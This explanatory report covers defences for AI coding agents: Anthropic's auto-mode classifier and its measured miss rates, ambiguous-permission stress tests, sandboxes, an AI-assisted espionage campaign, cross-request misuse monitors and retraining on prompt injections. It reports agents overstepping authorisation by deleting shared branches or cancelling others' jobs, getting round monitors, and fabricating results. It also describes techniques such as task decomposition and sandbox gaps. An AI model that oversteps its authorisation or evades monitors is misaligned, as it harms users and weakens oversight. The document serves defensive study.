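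### A fast check and a reasoned check

Anthropic's classifier is effectively a judge, because it is a general-purpose model with written instructions. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and is now Sonnet 5 by default. It first gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is yes, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides.

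The design resembles Anthropic's cascades for weapons questions, except that one model runs both the fast check and the reasoned one. Only the final instruction differs between the two checks, so the reasoned check can reuse most of the fast check's computation.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to bypass the block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This makes false alarms less disruptive, since the agent usually finds another route, and limits how long a hijacked or overeager agent can keep trying.

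The limit on repeated blocks matters because agents try to get round monitors. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, cites EvasionBench, a benchmark of 50 tasks that each require something a monitor forbids. The agents were not told to evade the monitor, but with three tries per task they got round it in up to 88% of cases, depending on the model.

### Why the classifier never reads the agent's reasoning

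The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes everything else the agent wrote, along with the tool outputs.

Anthropic withholds the agent's own words from the classifier because the classifier might accept a persuasive excuse, for example that the user has implicitly approved a deletion. AlignmentCheck reads the agent's words because a hijacked agent may reveal that it is following an attacker. Both arguments are sound, but the first applies to overeager agents, which will have a plausible reason for what they do, and the second to hijacked ones.

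Anthropic withholds tool outputs from the classifier because injections arrive in them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The classifier can block the call without seeing the file, because the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords there.

Anthropic found that the classifier did worse on a test set of real oversteps when it also received the agent's messages and the tool outputs. It missed the fewest oversteps when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because it did not receive the requests.

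Under this arrangement, if an agent cancels a computing job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for the protection against prompt injections.

### What counts as permission

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to clean up old Git branches, which are separate lines of work within a project. Some branches exist only on the user's computer, and others are on a server that colleagues share. Claude lists the branches on the server, selects those whose names fit a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. The classifier should block the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

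The general rule is that the agent's own choices are unauthorised until the user approves them, even if they are related to the user's goal. This rule would give a classifier a reason to stop the imaginary shop's assistant from cancelling all four late orders. The judges in LlamaFirewall and OpenAI Guardrails would probably allow the cancellations.

Under Anthropic's configuration guide, a user's explicit request can override some rules but not others. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. No request can override the rule against sending sensitive data out of the company, so the user has to run such a command personally or leave auto mode.

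Users can also forbid actions during a conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block attempts to send code to the server until the user withdraws the instruction. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space. If the condensed version leaves out the instruction, the classifier stops enforcing it. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

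Because permission comes from the user's messages, auto mode offers little protection against the user. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, tested auto mode on a series of tool calls. Auto mode allowed every call whose instruction was in the user's message. That is reasonable for programmers working on their own projects, but it would not suit the shop, whose customers may be dishonest.

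### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions when it announced auto mode. The table shows the error rate if every action flagged by the fast check stayed blocked, and the rate with both checks.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
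| Real oversteps by the agent | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Auto mode would hardly be usable without it, because at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average. The check lowers the rate to 0.4%, so reaching the limit would take about 5,000.

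If 0.4% of harmless actions trigger a false alarm, a session with 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996^200), assuming the errors are independent. This is why a blocked action doesn't end the session.

The 17% figure is much less certain than the 0.4% because it represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample may also be too easy. Anthropic collected it from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so it leaves out oversteps that nobody noticed. Those are probably subtler and may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

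In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

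Anthropic concluded that auto mode is a large improvement for people who skip permission checks entirely, but arguably worse for people who carefully review every action.

### A test built from ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not. The requests covered four tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling stale computing jobs, restarting faulty services and deleting old stored files. They varied how explicit the wording was, how many things it could refer to, and whether the system involved was low-risk or high-risk.

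In one example, the user asks Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". An answer key lists the jobs this request covers, based on ticket number, owner and system. It also lists jobs the agent must leave alone, such as a colleague's job with almost the same name.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the tasks in isolated test environments, with stand-ins for the usual command-line tools. Claude Opus then compared each of the 253 actions that changed something with the answer key. A person checked 50 of Opus's decisions and agreed with 44.

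| Actions | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Share of unsafe actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined by the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% |
| File edits that skipped the classifier (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% |
| All (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% |

File edits made up 36.8% of the actions. In the researchers' example, the user has not authorised the agent to cancel a job. The classifier blocks the normal cancellation command, but nothing checks the edit if the agent instead deletes the job's entry from a file in the project folder. The agent often could not find the expected command and used the next most natural tool, without trying to evade the classifier.

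This part of the result is partly due to the test environment, which kept its lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. In most companies such lists are on a server, and editing a local copy would not cancel any jobs. The gap is more serious where project files control live systems, as they do in some methods of managing servers. Ji and colleagues also point out that undoing an edit through version control assumes that someone reviews the edit, which is less likely during an automated session.

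File edits explain only part of the result, since the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it examined. A likely reason is that Claude Code hides tool outputs from the classifier. The name of a job's owner usually appears in an output, so the classifier can recognise a sweeping or destructive command but can't check whether a particular job belongs to the user. Lacking this information, it blocked more safe actions in high-risk systems (34.8%, compared with 9.2% elsewhere) and still missed 74.7% of the unsafe ones there.

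Overall, auto mode made little difference on these tasks. The agent completed about 42 of the 128 safely with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks.

Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts without exposing it to untrusted text. Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and tells the classifier the result. It also checks whether the destination of outgoing code is public or private. Neither check would identify the owner of a computing job.

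### Why 17% and 81% are not rival estimates

The two figures have different denominators. Anthropic's 17% is the share the classifier missed among oversteps that arose in ordinary work and that someone noticed. Ji and colleagues wrote every request to make the agent choose between neighboring permitted and forbidden targets. They also counted edits that the classifier never examined, and treated any target outside the answer key as unsafe, however minor the damage. They call their test a stress test and warn against treating its result as a rate for real traffic.

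The chance that a session ends in damage also depends on how often the agent oversteps, so neither miss rate is enough to estimate it. In the stress test, 142 of the 253 actions were unsafe. If only one in 1,000 were unsafe in ordinary work, 10,000 actions would include ten unsafe ones, and the classifier would let through about two at a miss rate of 17% or eight at 81%. Halving how often the agent oversteps would reduce that number as much as halving the miss rate.

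The stress test covers one model and one version of a classifier that Anthropic has since changed. It is still the better guide for users who give agents vague instructions about shared systems.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

On 14 August 2026 auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. It is now the default on every plan when Claude Code is used in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Anthropic justified the change with several studies.

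In the largest study, a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. Auto mode then judged the same commands. The counts below are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

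| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with the length of the session. Keeping routine approvals as a backup to auto mode would have added almost no protection, because testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

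The testers may have read the prompts less carefully than programmers usually do, since none of their own work was at risk. The study also used only clearly dangerous commands, which are the easiest for a classifier to catch. The test by Ji and colleagues suggests that auto mode would have done far worse if the danger had depended on whose files a command deleted.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also flag sessions in one mode more readily than in the other, which would change the percentages even if the two modes were equally dangerous.

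In a third study, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on attacks Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes the attacks Anthropic had studied, so the rate for new ones is probably somewhat higher.

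### None of 720 injections

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to indirect injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which it did not share with Anthropic, and ran each ten times. An attack succeeded if the agent did something irreversible that could harm the user, such as sending out sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding agent with a comparable automatic reviewer, succeeded 5.83% of the time.

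The result reflects mainly the models' own resistance. With all permission checks off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts on average. If that figure covers the same three models, it is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to stop. The test is good evidence that the complete product resists these 72 attacks, but it can't show how well the classifier would protect a more vulnerable model.

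Ten runs of one scenario also provide much less information than ten different scenarios. Counted as 72 independent attacks with no successes, the result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were not adaptive.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that a classifier is safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result. He doubted that any version of auto mode could recognise a malicious software package if installing it looked like a normal part of the task.

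Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got hostile code to run in most of a small number of trials against Opus 5 in auto mode, according to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026).

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. According to Crosley, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, which can't be expected to catch a determined attack made up of individually harmless steps. Anthropic considers the real boundary to be operating-system isolation combined with control over network connections.

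Anthropic tells users that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and in its guide to isolated environments it describes the classifier as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". It also wrote in a May engineering post that any probabilistic defence has a miss rate above zero.

Rehberger thought this reply did not fit with advertising a zero success rate for injections. Crosley thinks both statements can be true, because Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios, but that Anthropic should not have marketed the zero as a property of the product. That seems right, since a user who read only the August announcement could easily have concluded that no other precautions were needed, although it did say that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

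### The case for a sandbox

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, regardless of what the program tries to do. In Claude Code's sandbox, the user lists the files and internet domains that commands may access. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system enforces this list for each command and any programs it starts.

Since auto mode appeared, Willison has argued for restrictions that the operating system enforces. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wrote that he was unconvinced by AI-based protections against injection because they are not deterministic, so the same attack may fail once and succeed the next time. A rule that the operating system enforces gives the same result every time. In *How we contain Claude across products*, a post about Anthropic's sandboxes, Willison (2026) also noted that an attacker cannot extract a password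 that never enters the sandbox.

Sandboxes differ in how much they enclose. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but the agent's file-editing tools and connections to other services run outside it, so Anthropic considers it insufficient for unattended work. A container encloses the whole agent, and a virtual machine also gives it a separate operating system. Anthropic's cloud sessions run in virtual machines, with the user's GitHub login token kept outside.

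A stricter sandbox lets the agent do less until someone changes the settings, and each new capability requires another change. Anthropic gave this as a reason for building auto mode. A sandbox still allows whatever its owner has permitted, so an agent that can connect to a website can send that site any data it can read.

The table compares the two defences in three invented situations.

| What happens | Auto mode's classifier | A sandbox |
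|---|---|---|
| A program that looks harmless tries to send login keys to an unknown server | May allow the program to run | Blocks the connection if the server is not on the list |
| The agent posts private code on a site that the sandbox allows | Should block it | Allows it |
| The agent uses the user's login to cancel a colleague's job | May miss it | Allows it if the login is inside the sandbox |

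The last row shows the kind of mistake that Ji and colleagues tested, which a sandbox doesn't prevent. The agent needs access to the job system to do what the user asked, and that access also lets it cancel the wrong job. Giving the agent a login that works only on the user's own jobs would solve the problem without needing to detect the mistake.

Sandboxes can also have gaps. Crosley describes a September incident in which an agent at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot through the service that looks up internet addresses, which its sandbox had left open. A monitor raised an alert about twelve minutes later. OpenAI then improved its detection and added controls that block such connections at two separate points.

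Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. In its experiment, even testers who had seen only a few prompts approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands, so an approval prompt alone is probably not enough for a useful review.

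## Misuse spread over many requests in a 2025 espionage campaign

Auto mode's classifier checks whether Claude Code is going beyond what its user wants, so it offers little protection when the user wants to do harm. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. It published a report on the campaign that November and attributed it, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

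### What Claude did and what people did

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded.

The operators had built a program that ran many copies of Claude Code and connected them to outside tools, mostly free software that legitimate security testers also use. After an operator entered a target, the program had Claude survey the target's network and look for weaknesses. If the operator approved the next stage, Claude tried to break in, collected logins and searched the victim's databases. It sorted what it found by intelligence value, and the operator then decided what to steal.

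Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic said humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Claude also made up some results, reporting logins that did not work and presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its claims.

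### Harmless parts

The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their program also split each operation into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate, and no copy had the full context.

A harmless example shows how spreading a task over several requests can hide its purpose. Over a week, someone asks an assistant for a cake recipe for fifteen people, a message inviting Maria to a quiet dinner on Saturday, and a message asking thirteen friends to arrive half an hour before her. None of the requests mentions a surprise party, and someone who reads only the cake request has no way to guess that one is planned, but anyone who reads all three will recognise it.

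Anthropic's exchange classifier depends on the model combining the parts of a harmful task within one conversation. In the espionage campaign, the attackers' own program combined the results, so no conversation contained the complete attack. Splitting up an attack this way works well in computer security because attack and defence overlap, which also made requests to Fable 5 hard to classify.

Other kinds of misuse can also be spread over many requests. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT in what appeared to be a covert campaign to spread criticism of the United States. Some of their requests were to extract usernames from a text, remove links and format data for a worksheet, which any office worker might ask for.

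### How Anthropic noticed

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, said at a congressional hearing in December 2025 that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic runs several automated systems, including classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which search for known patterns in text or files. One of these systems, which Graham did not identify, raised an alarm, and a person started to investigate immediately.

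Anthropic's report attributes the alarm to the sustained nature of the attack. At the peak, the attackers' program made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. An attacker can make every request look innocent, but will find it harder to hide how many there are, how fast they arrive and how many organisations they concern. An operator can only measure these signals by keeping logs and tallying activity across each account.

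Logs can also connect a suspicious request to earlier ones. Google describes an attacker who asked its Gemini model for help with a compromised system and was refused. The attacker then claimed to be in a hacking contest, got an answer, and used the same excuse for several weeks. A later request would look plausible on its own, but a reviewer with the account's history would also see the refusal.

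Over the ten days after the alarm, Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. These steps could limit further damage, but some of the intrusions had already succeeded.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

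Reports on cyberattacks usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, which other organisations can search for in their own records. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic had published none, so defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them.

Other critics questioned what the AI had added. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but could not tell which tasks the AI had sped up compared with standard tools, or how often people had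 to step in. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released such models, so LeCun also had a stake in the argument.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Private sharing leaves out most potential victims and does not let outsiders check Anthropic's account.

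Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the program that directed Claude, which he called the hardest part. He also said that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and that it would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. The 80% to 90% figure covers tactical work, so it appears to leave out the building of the program. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its announcement, which had wrongly given the speed as thousands of requests per second.

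Anthropic's evidence therefore does not fully support its headline claim of a large cyberattack "without substantial human intervention". The narrower claim that one operator could do the work of about ten people fits Klein's account better, but it is still the company's own estimate.

### Summarising the summaries

Before the campaign, Anthropic had developed a way to look for harm across many requests. In October 2024 it released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, and it expected that some misuse would not be visible in a single conversation. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which produces fake clicks to defraud advertisers.

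Suppose an account has 300 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. That is 30 million tokens, too much for a model to read at once. Hierarchical summarisation deals with them in stages:

1. A model summarises each conversation in a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used. One summary might record that Claude opened a page and clicked an advert.
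2. A model reads all the summaries together. At 300 tokens each they come to 90,000 tokens, which fits in one input. It writes a report on the account that sorts the activity into types, analyses possible harms and cites representative conversations. In this example, it might find that nearly every conversation consists of clicking adverts.
3. The model also assigns the account to a harm tier, using definitions and examples in its instructions. Software uses the tier to decide which accounts people should review.
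4. A reviewer reads the report. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer checks the cited conversations and a random sample of others, then decides whether to warn or ban the user.

The random sample matters because the model chose the citations. A model that has reached a wrong conclusion about an account will probably cite the conversations that best support that conclusion.

The model's instructions also tell it to flag obvious harms that are not on its list. This let the system catch attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which a classifier trained on a fixed list of harms might have missed.

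Anthropic staff compared 300 summaries of single conversations with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to determine harm. At that rate, about 12 of the summaries would be inaccurate. Reviewers would still be able to detect a click farm, but they could miss a single dangerous conversation. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on whole accounts highly reliable in practice, but published no detection rate or false-positive rate for them.

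The system usually groups conversations by user, so it would produce fifty reports on an attacker with fifty accounts. Each report would cover a small amount of innocent-looking activity. Graham testified that the espionage group used a network of many accounts.

### Following one conversation

Researchers have measured detection rates for a simpler problem, in which the attacker splits a task over several requests in the same conversation. In *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (2025), Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues built a test set by turning harmful tasks for agents into series of harmless-looking requests. They also proposed a judge that rereads the conversation as each new request arrives.

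Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) extended these tests in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They used 582 harmful and 583 harmless series, typically of seven requests, and had Google's Gemma 4 model play the agent and simulate its tools. They also included agents that encountered a prompt injection and either obeyed or ignored it. The table shows results for five judges, all running on Gemma 4, with thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

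| What the judge reads | What it judges | Split tasks flagged | Split tasks first flagged at the right time | Obeyed injections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% |
| All user messages and tool outputs so far (one of Chen and colleagues' prompts) | Whether the goal is harmful | 94.4% | 13.6% | No usable threshold |
| The whole conversation so far | The intent of the requests together | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold |
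| The whole conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% |
| Quotations that another model call picks out | The quoted evidence | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% |

A judge that read only the latest message caught 78% of the split tasks, and reading the history raised this to about 95%. Many of the pieces in this test therefore can't have looked as harmless as they were meant to, and real attackers may split their work more carefully.

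A flag is well timed if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. Most badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. A security team may welcome an early flag on a real attack, so this figure makes the judges look worse than they are. The judges of intent failed on injections for a similar reason. They reacted to the hostile text whether or not the agent obeyed it, and Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as a false alarm if the agent ignored the injection.

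The 10% allowance for false alarms is a bigger problem, because it is 200 times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's final weapons classifiers flagged.

### Linking different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder problem of work spread over separate accounts. A weak model that anyone can run privately attempted hacking-competition tasks by directing several copies of OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.2, each of which received one narrow piece of the work. The weak model solved 37% to 40% of the hardest tasks this way, but none on its own. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught only about 20% of these attacks, although it caught nearly all attacks that stayed within one conversation.

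Their own monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. It then converts the text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and adds the request to the closest existing group, which can include requests from any account. When a group is suspicious enough, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest request.

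Suppose a standard monitor blocks any request that scores 0.8 or more, and five accounts each send a request that scores 0.4. All five would pass. If the requests are grouped, their scores add up to 2.0, which could trigger the joint review. Thirty students working on the same security assignment might also be grouped this way, so the review has to tell them apart from attackers.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
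|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linking accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linking accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking accounts helped at both levels and let the monitor catch campaigns about 30% earlier. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor, because the joint review is rare. But both monitors did worse with more harmless traffic, and real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, but a real attacker could then continue from another account.

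Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months, with full access to its workings. They found ways to delay the joint review by making related requests look less alike, which led to changes in the design. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak tend to try many variants.

### Similar cases in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic writes that the 2025 group's methods have spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by public software that does much of what the group's program did. One Russian-speaking espionage operator targeted more than 20 organisations. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14 of them. People still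 chose the targets and reviewed the results. Anthropic published attackers' addresses for several of these cases, which answers the main complaint about its 2025 report, though not for the 2025 campaign.

Some of the attacks were fast. One group went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The two weeks Anthropic needed in 2025 would be far too long for an attack like that.

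Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers differ from low-risk ones more in how they coordinate AI agents than in technical skill. The sample includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught, and those best at hiding may differ. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) similarly describes attackers moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of generative models.

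Stolen accounts make this harder to detect. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program use a model, and switched between them so that the traffic mixed with the owners' own. A monitor that evaluates each account would then be evaluating a company's legitimate work together with the attacker's, and banning the account would cut off the company.

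Attackers also use several providers. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that groups planned operations with ChatGPT and carried them out with other models. OpenAI confirmed that Anthropic had flagged an attacker that OpenAI had disrupted earlier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) repeated that such activity is seldom limited to one platform. Each company has only its own logs, so even a perfect monitor at one company would miss the parts of an operation carried out elsewhere. Graham said that Anthropic had shared the traces of the 2025 campaign with other AI companies, but a company can share traces only after it has detected the activity.

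### The privacy cost

Every method that works across requests requires the operator to keep users' conversations and compare them. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". These logs would show when any customer works and rests, as they did for the 2025 group. According to Graham and Klein, the group kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks, stayed away at weekends and stopped for a national holiday, which helped link it to China.

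False alarms are a further drawback because they may lead people to read innocent users' conversations. In Brown and colleagues' test with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, a refusal rate of 1.47% would mean about 400 wrongly refused conversations out of 27,200. On most models, the action-based judges in Pramod and colleagues' tests also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had immediately refused the harmful request, leaving nothing to prevent.

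Hierarchical summarisation lets reviewers open only the conversations they need to check, though a model still processes every conversation. Anthropic restricts access to the summaries as tightly as access to the original conversations, and only its Safeguards team uses the system. Deleting logs sooner would protect users better, but an operator that keeps them for only a week can't recognise a campaign that lasts a month.

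Some signals need much less personal information. If thirty accounts each ask the imaginary online shop for a 40-euro refund, every request is within the refund limit, but together they cost the shop 1,200 euros. The shop could catch this by counting refunds per delivery address and bank card, without reading any of the chats.

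## Retraining agents on successful attacks with PIPETTE

Operators can use the attacks they catch as training data. For example, after the Amazon report on Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier to stop the reported technique. Many companies now regularly collect attacks that worked, generate variants, retrain a detector or the model itself, and test again. A November 2026 study found that a larger collection of successful attacks can make the retrained agent easier to hijack.

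### The cycle at Google

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the cycle for the Gemini features in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office apps. Google gathers attacks from its own red-teamers, automated attack tools, outside researchers in its reward programme, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, and record its technique and effect in a catalogue.

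Software then generates variants of the catalogued attacks. Google retrains its classifiers on some variants and tests them on others held back from training. It also rewrites the instructions for its judges and trains Gemini to ignore such injections. Finally, it simulates attacks on the apps with the updated defence on and off, and compares the results.

Retraining is slow, so Google first responds to an urgent threat by changing a rule-based defense, such as a text pattern that blocks the known attack. Gavish writes that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful without hurting routine work, but gives no figures.

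### Learning from one example per technique

In November 2024, Peng, Michael and colleagues ran an early test of this approach in *Rapid Response*, asking how many examples a defence needs. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak techniques. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variants of each example, imitating its style but asking for other harmful things. The researchers fine-tuned a classifier on the variants and on harmless conversations.

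The retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions, such as requests in a different code, more than 15-fold. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Text patterns written by a model also worked well against the same kinds of attack, but lost far more of their effect against the altered ones.

The experiment assumed that the operator notices a successful jailbreak soon afterwards, which is often the hard part. The researchers also chose the altered versions in advance, so nobody was trying to get past the retrained classifier.

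### Why fixed attacks overstate a defence

A fixed set of attacks contains techniques that worked on some earlier system. A defence can stop all of them by learning their wording, but a real attacker who fails will try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), adaptive attackers got past all twelve published defences they faced, and got past most of those defences more than 90% of the time.

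He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on agents running Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaged across defences, the most successful fixed attack against each defence had a success rate of 21.7%, and the most successful adaptive attack had a rate of 41.8%. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers had chosen as vulnerable.

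Even an adaptive test can miss a weakness if the attacker keeps to familiar techniques. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only one family of techniques, that share fell to 36%.

### More successful attacks, weaker agent

The group behind the Qwen3-4B comparison, from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, then examined the training data in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 simulated tasks. Each tool trains a language model to write injections and rewards it whenever the agent carries out the attacker's task. PISmith hijacked the agent at least once on 385 tasks and produced 7,132 working injections.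 RL-Hammer hijacked it on 187 tasks and produced 4,282.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection. Each agent got a reward of 1 if it completed the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. They then tested both agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three kinds of attack that neither had trained on. One was fixed, and the other two kept rewriting an injection for up to about 250 attempts. The most successful attack succeeded on 19 tasks against the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection and on 11 against the other agent.

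He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Meta's Llama 8B and with a second training method, in which the model learns to copy its own actions from runs without an attack. The table also includes agents trained on attacks from PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 of 40 hijacked | 19 | 8 |
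| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
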